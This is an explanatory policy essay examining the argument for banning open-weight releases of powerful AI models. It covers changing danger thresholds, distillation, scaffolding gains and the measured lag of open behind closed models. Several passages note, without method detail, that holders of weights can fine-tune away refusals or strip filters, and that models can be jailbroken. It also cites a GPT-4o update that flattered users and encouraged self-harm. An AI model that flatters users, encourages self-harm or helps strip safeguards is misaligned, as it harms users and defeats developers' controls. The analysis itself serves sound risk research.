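# The Threshold Argument Against Openly Releasing Powerful AI Models

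## The argument and the reply to it

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A closed, or proprietary, model stays on the developer's servers, and customers can use it only through an app or a programming interface. If the developer instead puts the file on the internet for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. Whether the law should allow this for the most powerful models is an old dispute by the standards of AI policy, and it resurfaced in the summer of 2026. On July 16, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes widespread talk of restrictions in Washington.

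One argument for a ban turns up again and again. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks, in *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), wrote it down in order to criticise it. The post went up on 3 November 2023, by the listing on the *Open Source AI* page of LessWrong, a forum where people who worry about advanced AI argue with each other. As Marks reports it, many of those people reason like this:

1. There is some level of AI capability, call it T, such that if everyone had a system above T, it would be an existential threat in today's world.
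2. On the current trajectory, somebody will one day openly release a system above T.
3. Therefore open release is likely to lead to human extinction, and governments should ban it.

This is the threshold argument. Many people apply the same logic to outcomes short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if we also assume that a system above T will be about as dangerous on release day as it would be now. The claim about T concerns what would happen if everybody had such a system today, but the release happens on some unknown later date. T(now) is the level that would be catastrophic given today's defences, and T(release) is the level that would be catastrophic given the defences of release day. The premises imply that a model above T(now) will be openly released, but the conclusion requires one above T(release), which could be much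 higher.

Marks focuses his reply on this gap. He argues that by the time somebody first tries to release a system above T, the world will have changed in various ways, and closed systems with capabilities far beyond T will probably exist. He concludes that the AI safety community worries too much about open models. Instead of a ban, he would let developers release a model once society has protected itself against the harms the model makes possible.

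He gives two illustrations. In one, it's 2100 and people are colonising Mars with the help of a superintelligence that does what they want. Putting the weights of GPT-5 online would presumably not be a catastrophe in that world. (In 2023 GPT-5 was still a future model, and it stood for whatever model people would fear next.) That's enough to show that the danger of releasing a model's weights depends on the world around it. But the example is an unusually easy case, because people have had most of a century to prepare and already have a friendly superintelligence. It refutes the claim that a model should never be released, but offers little help to a regulator worried about next year.

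His other example is closer to a real policy. In it, the best open model is always two years behind the best closed one, which Marks calls GPT-SoTA, for "state of the art". Businesses use GPT-SoTA throughout the economy. It also detects and prevents certain kinds of attack, and the open model isn't capable enough to do serious harm without GPT-SoTA catching it. In that world, as long as people can trust GPT-SoTA, open models aren't what kills them.

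This assumes that the lead lasts, that somebody uses the stronger model to guard the right places, and that the stronger model wins. Marks stipulates all of this, and also that GPT-SoTA behaves well. He justifies assuming good behaviour by arguing that anyone who expects misaligned closed systems to kill us first should worry about those instead. The two-year figure was his rough estimate in 2023, when Meta's open LLaMA-2 seemed a little worse than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then 20 months old. The gap has since shrunk to less than a year.

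Marks endorsed the post only about 50%, which he called below his typical bar for posting. He had thought about the subject for about 15 hours and had not shown the post to any relevant experts. He mainly doubted whether testers could foresee every new harm from a model before its release. A handful of evaluators would have to anticipate harms that millions of users with equally good tools could find, and a model that is harmless when combined with today's best closed system might become dangerous when combined with next year's.

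He also thought it a reasonable guess that within a few years frontier models would be able to cause major catastrophes if released, and that nobody would manage to fix the weak points before runaway AI progress began, even with help from the best AI. He conceded that in that case his proposal amounts to "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". His reply therefore requires both supporters and opponents of a ban to make a claim about the state of the world when a model is released, and it doesn't justify releasing every model.

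### What a release gives away

A mistake about release day would matter less if a developer could take a model back. Marks, like most people writing in 2023, refers to "open source" AI, but "open-weight" is more exact. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, open-source software has a licence that lets people use and change it more or less freely, and an open-source AI model would also come with its training code and data. Most downloadable models don't. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licences and come without the training code. The difference hardly matters for the threshold argument, since the weights are the part a malicious user needs.

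The developer of a closed model controls access to it and can see what people ask for, block dangerous requests, close accounts, fix a newly found flaw for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Releasing the weights gives up nearly all of this control, and the developer can't make anyone install an update. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual troublemakers, but a determined person can still get the model if anyone has kept a copy.

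Built-in refusals aren't very reliable after release either. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. But someone who has the weights can train the model further on harmful examples until it complies, or delete the separate code that filters its answers. Most users lack the skill or motive to do this, but one person who manages it can share the altered copy with everyone else, so the average user is a poor guide to the risk.

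Some evidence suggests that other safeguards hold up better. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. OpenAI used similar techniques in gpt-oss, its first open-weight release since 2019, and found that even deliberately corrupted versions fell short of its threshold for high capability. These results are encouraging, but filtering works by keeping a model below T in one field, so it does not make a model above T safe to release.

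Closed models are also vulnerable. Users find prompts that get around their refusals, and thieves could copy the weights, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. But the developer of a closed model can respond to most failures after release, while an open release has to be safe from the start.

The judgment that a model is harmless also has to remain correct after release. A commenter replying to Marks pointed out that people keep finding better ways to retrain old models and build tools around them, so a model that was harmless on release day might not stay harmless. The commenter put the chance of a sudden jump in capability from such improvements at perhaps 1 to 5%, and thought that even such a jump probably wouldn't threaten humanity's existence.

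### Who argues this way

The argument Marks reconstructed from what he thought people vaguely believed is not a straw man. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a version of it in April 2023, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He began with the case for openness, which is that it keeps a few companies from holding all the power. Then he asked his audience to imagine an AI that could set up a biological research lab on its own, including renting the space and hiring the technicians. He considered open release of weaker models "a great thing", but said that at some point "it will be obviously irresponsible to open source models". He allowed that people could debate where that point lies, and said that OpenAI kept its models closed at the time more because of competition than safety. He didn't discuss what other systems would exist when that point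 came.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, contains an answer to Marks. They hold that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and conclude that "access to AI systems that can engineer weapons of mass destruction must have restrictions". Their model is the way great powers have long kept fissile material away from terrorists. They point out that a defender has to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. They cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal of money without producing an impermeable shield. If attackers keep that kind of advantage, time and a better closed model won't protect people. But the advantage is an empirical claim, and it could hold in biology and fail in computer security.

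The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), is blunter: "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He grants that people can disagree about the level at which models become dangerous, and about whether to measure it absolutely or against the closed frontier of the day. He also admits that the minimum dangerous level "has proven higher than I expected", which illustrates how hard T is to place in advance. But he thinks that, past some point, hardening society against the few specific threats anyone can think of stops working. He doesn't call for a ban in the passage, and he allows that some people may think an unsafe release is still worth doing.

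Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also agrees with much of the argument about danger but opposes the ban. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that open weights are very hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would use the results to determine whether open models pose a greater risk.

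The most careful statement of the worry comes from somebody who rejects its conclusion. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and former member of OpenAI's board, set out the following chain of reasoning, common in AI safety circles, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025):

1. AI is getting more capable, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point those capabilities could make it much easier for bad actors to hack critical infrastructure or release novel bioweapons.
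3. The world contains enough bad actors that some will try.
4. Society isn't currently set up to stop such attacks reliably, and a single one could kill thousands or millions of people.
5. The only way to manage the risk is a hardcore nonproliferation strategy that prevents widespread access to such models.

Toner finds everything up to the last step basically right. This version is easier to defend than the one Marks attacks, because it needs no claim about extinction and it specifies who would do the harm. But it has the same weakness, since it relies on society not *currently* being set up to stop attacks that would come later.

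Her objection to the fifth step is mostly practical. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it, and what requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Blocking access permanently would therefore take increasingly intrusive policing and achieve less and less. She would rather use the interval before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. She writes that using frontier models to defend against weaker ones can work "to some extent in some cases" as one part of that preparation. This is much more cautious than Marks's picture of GPT-SoTA catching everything.

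### The reply since 2023

In *Some thoughts on open-source AI* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo took up the idea of a waiting period before release, which he credited to Marks. He said that open models would ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world could prepare for the big risks. He thought at the time that open models already lagged by that much.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the most dramatic version of the reply in an exchange reproduced in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026). He supposed that a minor lab might release the equivalent of a February 2027 frontier model, perhaps in 2028. By then, "an army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military, and would probably discover any terrorist group using the open model to build a bioweapon. The post objects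 that such protection looks a lot like worldwide surveillance, which no country could impose on its own, and that early signs of AI help with bioweapons have arrived but the army of superintelligences hasn't. I think the objection challenges Kokotajlo's timing more than his logic, since a big enough lead might well protect people if it existed when they needed it.

People still disagree about how much a small lead is worth. In April 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a gap of roughly six months does little to reduce the underlying risk, since anyone can strip the guardrails from an open model once it arrives. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander assumes the same gap but is less worried about AI systems seizing power. If the closed models are on our side, he argues, they will have half a year to warn us and prepare. He worries more about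 deliberate misuse by humans. To limit that, he relies less on the lead than on governments, which he expects to clamp down after a first, smaller disaster.

Who is right depends on how far ahead closed models will be when an open model first crosses the dangerous level, and on whether people will have used that lead to build working defences by then. It also depends on whether better tools help defenders enough in the field concerned, because even a long lead is of little use against an attack that nobody can stop.

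## Why the level that counts as dangerous changes over time

T is a level of ability, but people worry about harm, which depends on more than a model's ability. Older industries usually state the risk they will accept as an amount of harm. American aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely at most once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, and take certain precautions when a model can do certain things. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that such thresholds often ignore everything outside the model, such as who is likely to attack.

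The capability needed to cause a given amount of harm rises or falls with a country's defences, even if the amount of harm the country can tolerate stays the same for decades. So let T(t) be the lowest level of capability at which universal access would be catastrophic, given the defences and tools that exist at date t. Developers of open models accept that the date matters. The Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It says that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient society is when the model is released.

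### The missing premise

Let O(t) be the capability of the best open-weight model at date t. The threshold argument moves from O(t) exceeding T(now) to O(t) exceeding T(t), the threshold on that same day. That step needs a premise about how T changes, and the original argument has none. Either of these would repair it:

1. T never rises. Then any open model above T(now) is also above the threshold of its own day, and the conclusion follows at once.
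2. T rises, but open models improve faster. If O(t) gains on T(t) by at least some fixed amount every year, it eventually overtakes.

The second version needs the fixed amount because open models could gain on the threshold every year and still never reach it, if each gain were smaller than the last. This version therefore depends on a forecast of two rates of progress that holds long enough for open models to reach the threshold.

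The first version is easier to defend than it looks, even though people fix weaknesses all the time, because a model can be dangerous in many ways and the one that requires the least capability sets T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated fraud becomes catastrophic at a capability of 50, engineered pathogens at 70, and a third attack, which nobody can stop, at 90. T is then 50. Solving the fraud problem raises T to 70, and solving the pathogen problem as well raises it to 90. Further work on fraud and pathogens can't raise it any higher.

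A supporter of a ban can therefore accept that defences will improve. They only have to claim that T has a ceiling and that open models will pass it. A commenter on *Thoughts on open source AI* made roughly this point, arguing that a few harms that are much easier to cause than to prevent would be enough to make Marks's plan fail. The commenter expected more such harms as AI becomes more general, because a general system can do more kinds of things.

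### Weaknesses people can fix, and ones they can't

Marks's clearest example of a rising threshold comes from cryptography. SHA-1 is a method for turning a file into a short fingerprint, and many programs relied on it to check that nobody had tampered with a file. Google found a way to break it and published proof that the attack worked, but held back the details others would need to copy it quickly and gave everyone 90 days to stop using SHA-1. An AI model that could find the same attack would have been a serious problem before the switch. The attack doesn't threaten anyone who has switched, so T for that attack has risen even though the models haven't changed.

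A threshold can also rise when the model's advice stays just as good but a later step gets harder. Marks suggests shutting down DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders, or making them screen with the best closed model. A would-be terrorist with good instructions would then have trouble buying the materials. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, describes this approach more generally. It divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to more. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread, and this amounts to raising T.

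Somebody has to do this work, though, because a software patch that nobody installs does not change T. Another of Marks's commenters predicted that people would promise to have a biodefence plan ready in four years, fail to finish it, and then push for release anyway. They would be treating T as if it rose just because time had passed.

As an example of a threshold that never rises, Marks imagines an AI that discovers "this one weird trick for turning rocks and air into a black hole". If there's no plausible defence, he says, nobody should ever release that model. Even if the Mars colonists in his other example have cured every disease and secured every computer by 2100, the recipe would still destroy the Earth.

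Real cases are less clear-cut. Even if nothing can stop a finished weapon, the authorities might catch people while they are building it. A commenter asked what happens if the only proper defence against bioweapons is monitoring the whole internet. In that case T could rise, but only through surveillance that many people would refuse to accept. Whether a threshold is fixed can therefore depend on which defences are politically acceptable, as well as on which are physically possible.

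This affects how long a developer should have to wait. In *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, Richard Ngo calls for a fixed waiting period because he expects an open-ended one to be delayed by bureaucracy and special interests. Marks would set no deadline, so if a defence takes ten years, the developer waits ten years. Ngo's version works well for weaknesses that people know how to fix but haven't fixed yet. Where no defence exists, everyone is as exposed at the end of a fixed wait as at the start.

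### How an old model becomes more dangerous

The threshold T can also fall, because people keep finding ways to do more with a model after its weights are released. Suppose we rate every model by what it could do on its release day. If new tools let a model rated 60 do what used to require one rated 75, then a threshold of 75 has in effect dropped to 60.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it reason step by step. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same gain. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator and a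 search engine, beat GPT-3 on mathematical and factual questions, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train.

These techniques are also cheap. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, so people who could never afford to build a frontier model can afford to improve one. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't put much trust in any single estimate. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, whereas more training usually helps with nearly everything, so a twentyfold gain on one test doesn't mean that T has fallen by that much on every task.

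People who have an open-weight model can improve it, although Scott Alexander says in a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights* that they can only use it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's closed Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On a 30-problem American mathematics contest for high school students, its score rose from 8 to 17, compared with 18 for the Gemini model it had learned from.

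Google released that Gemini model after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so nobody could have run this experiment on the day Qwen2.5 came out. High school mathematics isn't dangerous, but the same thing could happen with a dangerous skill.

Other improvements leave the weights unchanged and add a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly, keeps track of what it has done and lets it act in steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such programs, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of a set of software engineering tasks with the worst scaffold and 53.6% with the best. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, so stronger models may depend less on good scaffolding, at least on tasks they already mostly solve.

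Marks's worry that an old open model might become dangerous when combined with the next closed one was speculation in 2023, but there is now some evidence that strong models can make weak ones more capable in this way. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds to help weaker ones solve puzzles about what people know and believe. The strong models saw only 5% of the puzzles. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%, and this weaker model gained more than a stronger one did.

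Much of the improvement came from moving reasoning from the weak model into ordinary computer code. In that sense the strong model did a good part of the reasoning, and if it's closed, its developer can monitor it and refuse dangerous requests. This makes Marks's case less alarming, but the concern remains. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) presents evidence that people can misuse models together even when each is safe alone. Anyone with a finished scaffold or set of training examples can also share it as easily as the weights. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, put their 1,000 training examples online.

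Researchers still disagree about how far scaffolding can take an old model. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between making a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do and enabling it to do new ones. They let an AI agent improve the scaffolds around several open-weight models. On questions that require looking up several facts, a model with 8 billion parameters then did better on its first attempt than a model from the same family four times its size with the original scaffold. But the advantage disappeared on the hard questions. Given 128 attempts at each, the small model solved 71% of them with the original scaffold and 71% to 73% with the improved ones, while the larger model solved 78%. Better scaffolds did help a different model solve new problems on hard tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, raising the share it solved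 at least once from 83% to between 89% and 92%.

If a catastrophe requires something the old model never manages, better scaffolding may not lower T much. It could still lower T a lot if the model manages the task one time in fifty and the attacker can't risk many failures. Scaffolds can also do more than make a model more reliable. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out each step of a scaffold but unable to represent the whole computation by itself.

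Most of these gains are gradual, and testers can allow for them. The sudden jump that one of Marks's commenters feared is harder to plan for. Another commenter replied that people now have enough experience with retraining and scaffolding to guess how large further gains might be and leave a safety margin, though something unprecedented could still happen. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer", with precautions that start below the level known to be hazardous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that covers improvements after testing. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out.

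### Safe on release day and safe afterwards

If T(t) drops below the capability of a closed model, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model. An open model can't be withdrawn, so its capability has to be below the lowest value that T will reach from release day on. It could be harmless when it comes out and again ten years later, but still enable a catastrophe during eight months in between, when a new closed model has made it easier to misuse and defenders haven't caught up.

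*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Tse and colleagues advise that if a released model turns out to be unacceptably risky, the response has to shift to everyone else who can reduce the danger. They would have to raise T, because nobody can lower the model's capability after its release.

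This also weakens Alexander's case for relying on governments to clamp down after a first disaster. He expects a small one to come first, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He admits that attempts are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not happen in time. But even a government that acts promptly can only stop later releases. If the model used in the small attack is already public, people can keep improving it.

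Things could get worse if frontier progress stopped. One commenter imagined closed developers stalling, or pausing because they couldn't make their next models safe, while people kept improving the open models already in circulation. T would keep falling, and defenders would have no stronger model to help them raise it again.

Requiring a model to be safe on every later date is demanding, but a weak enough model can meet that standard. Marks thought in 2023 that LLaMA-2 probably enabled no significant new harms, and a model that far below T could later improve a lot without becoming catastrophic. The standard is hard to meet for models just below T, which are the ones people argue about.

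The timing reply therefore weakens the case for a permanent ban more than the case for a temporary one. A permanent ban on releasing any model above T(now) makes sense only if such a release will never become safe, and a rising threshold is a good reason to doubt that. But anyone who wants to release a particular model this year has to show that it's below T today and that T won't fall far enough to reach it. The chance that T will rise by 2100 doesn't support either claim. One of Marks's commenters argued that a plan whose key assumption has a 50% chance of being right, with no good way to improve the odds, may have almost no chance of being a good plan. That's a strong reason to hold a model back until the defences exist, but only a weak reason to do so afterwards. Marks's own rule is consistent with this, though his example of the next closed model suggests that the rule also needs a safety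 margin.

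## Why closed models are usually ahead when an open model arrives

The timing reply needs stronger closed models to exist on the day somebody releases a dangerous open one. Closed models were ahead when Marks wrote in 2023, but that could have been an accident of the moment. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give an economic reason to expect it. They start from a simple formula. If a developer invests i dollars in computing power for training, the performance p of the resulting model is

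p = f(i)

The function f describes how chips turn dollars into calculations and a training method turns those calculations into performance. Engineers keep improving both chips and training methods, so the same budget buys a better model every year. "Performance" here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. The abilities people worry about, such as breaking into computers, come with better performance, but they can appear suddenly.

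Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of how fast f improves. The number of calculations AI chips could do per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the number of calculations needed for a given standard of image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the price by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The actual cost of training a program to classify photos from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy fell about as fast, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

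The price of a given level of performance therefore falls, and more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The two happen together because both describe the same improvement in f.

Their example has three actors: a large investor trying to build the best model in the world, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains a new capability X once its performance passes a certain level. The numbers below are invented. Each cell shows the actor's budget multiplied by the efficiency at that time, and X requires 1,000.

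| Time | Efficiency | Large investor (budget 100) | Secondary actor (budget 10) | Individual (budget 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Nobody has X at time 0. The large investor gets it at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2 and the individual at time 3. By then the large investor has a hundred times what X requires. Its model is still better than the individual's, though not a hundred times as capable, because each extra dollar usually adds less capability than the one before.

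If everyone uses the same chips and methods, the developer that spends the most generally has the best model at any given time. How long the others take to catch up depends on the ratio of the budgets. At 3.6-fold a year, a developer with half the leader's budget reaches the same level about six and a half months later, and one with a tenth of it about 22 months later.

Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. Leaders increase their budgets over time. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Leaders also keep their best methods to themselves, so they have a better f than everyone else. Growing budgets and private methods both lengthen the lead, but it shrinks when performance nears a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more can improve performance very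 little, and small developers can catch up.

The developers that spend the most usually reach new capabilities first, but there are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did, and a developer with little money could build a similarly specialised biological tool. A developer that spends heavily may also fail to detect a dangerous capability when testing its own model, and outsiders may then find it first.

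Still, falling costs complicate the threshold argument. They are the best support for its second premise, that somebody will eventually release a model above T, because they keep adding to the number of developers who could. But they also let the biggest spenders build more capable models. Anyone who relies on the access effect to predict the release should also expect better models to exist by then, unless something stops the leaders from using the performance effect.

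Toner distinguishes between targeting the frontier, meaning whatever models are most advanced at the time, and targeting a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Governments have some hope of monitoring the frontier because few organisations can afford to build models there. A fixed level gets harder to monitor as reaching it takes fewer resources. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year, until the authorities have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Export controls on chips might limit who can build a frontier model, but they won't stop somebody from putting eight chips together in a basement.

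Attackers need a model that reaches a fixed level of capability, even if better models exist, and that capability can spread quickly. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less.

### Who gives a powerful model away

The formula doesn't determine who publishes. If the biggest spender published the weights of its best model, there would be no lag between a closed model first reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it. Meta came close to this in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI found that the model was level with the best closed model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

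Usually, though, the company with the best model has the most to lose by giving it away, because customers pay extra for the best. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, closed providers took 96% of model revenue from May to September 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Yet eight of the ten most heavily used models there in August 2026 were cheaper, open-weight models.

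A company that is behind has less revenue to lose by releasing its model openly, and a release can bring it attention and trust that it would struggle to buy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its app briefly topped Apple's US download chart, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). After the success of Kimi K3, Moonshot told investors that it planned to go public within six months. Open weights also help win over customers who might not otherwise trust a foreign developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), points out that users can run such a model without sending data to the provider, and that the provider can't change or retire it.

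The motives for open release have limits, because any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model and undercut the developer that paid for it. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which cost $0.28 per million tokens (short pieces of text) from DeepSeek and $0.18 from the cheapest competitor. Alibaba publishes a range of Qwen models but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-term path of open models as depending more on economics than on ability. A developer might spend too much on a model above T to give it away.

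Other things could delay or prevent a release. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the US government tightened its rules for Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. The developer Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) has reportedly postponed releases as a result. A developer or a government might also decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, or progress might stop before reaching T.

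Most of these would delay a release without ruling it out, because the threshold argument requires only one developer to publish. Suppose that every developer able to train a model above T has a 10% chance of publishing it, independently of the rest. With five such developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With thirty it's 96%, and the access effect keeps adding developers. The independence assumption is weak, though. Most of the best open models come from China, so one Chinese regulation could hold back nearly all of them at once, and a bad enough accident could deter developers everywhere. Without something that affects all developers, it is reasonable to expect that someone will release such a model. Thieves could also copy a closed developer's weights, which might reduce the lag to almost nothing.

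### Learning from the leader

Open developers do better than their computing budgets suggest. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, though it labels that figure speculative. It estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about an eleventh as many. The two models score nearly the same on Epoch's index, at 150 and 148. If training methods for language models improved only as fast as those for image recognition, saving a factor of eleven would have taken more than two and a half years. Language models may well improve faster, but the gap between six months and two and a half years is large.

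Part of the explanation is probably distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers (with the reasoning, if the model displays it), and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The s1 experiment did this on a small scale, training an open Qwen model on a Gemini model's answers. Distillation lets the developer skip much of the expensive trial and error by which the stronger model learned. Ideas also spread in other ways, such as when employees change companies.

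Distillation became a political issue in 2026. American developers complained that Chinese companies were copying their models. Hindustan Times reported that by July some people in the Trump administration wanted to put the makers of Chinese models on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using those models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

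In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz tried to work out how much distillation from Anthropic's Claude models had contributed to Kimi K3. He thought it had clearly contributed but was "clearly nothing close to the whole story". Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any open model before it, and he attributed many of its gains to size. He also noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so there was no sudden leap to explain.

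Closed developers have started to make their models harder to copy. They hide their models' reasoning, so a copier sees only the finished answers, and in October Anthropic described further measures against distillation. Tom's Hardware estimated in November that such defences, if they slow Chinese developers further, could lengthen the lag from the current three to six months to about nine. That is a journalist's projection, and it doesn't separate the effect of the defences from that of the chip rules.

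Distillation is only a limited threat to the timing reply because it requires a stronger model to copy from. A developer that relied on distillation alone would normally stay behind, though perhaps not by much. The copying also can't begin until outsiders can use the stronger model, so a closed developer can prevent it by keeping its best model in-house, although the model could still be stolen.

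### How people measure the lag

The best open models trail the best closed ones. The lag is how long open models take to match a capability level that closed models have already reached, and the capability gap is how much better the best closed model is on a given date. When progress speeds up, the same lag means a bigger gap. Zvi made this point about Kimi K3, which he guessed was about six months behind: "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now."

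Many reports give only the difference in scores between closed and open models. In November 2026, Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* described a test by the evaluation company Vals in which models tried to break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model reached about 81% of its objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. These scores don't show whether closed models passed 73% two months or a year earlier.

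Two of Epoch AI's estimates of the general lag use its Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch measured how much later open models reached each score that both closed and open models had reached, using models released since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch reported as about three months. Because the scores are noisy, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if the remaining difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, released about 14 months after GPT-4, therefore counted as matching it with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126.

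For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. If catching up instead requires the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the same data give a gap of six months.

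*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on each of 17 tests, one of which the post's own team runs. On each test, the team marked a series of scores, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open model reaching it. Few tests cover every important model, so the team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an untested model would probably have reached a score earlier, overruled it in some cases, and discarded the doubtful intervals, leaving about 110. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

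The obvious explanation is that open developers train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting their models until the scores go up. Private questions make this harder. But several flaws in the private tests could exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky early score. The team still suspects that the lag is even longer on real work, because the big closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers, though it calls this speculation. Epoch did find a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture,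 which probably few developers train for.

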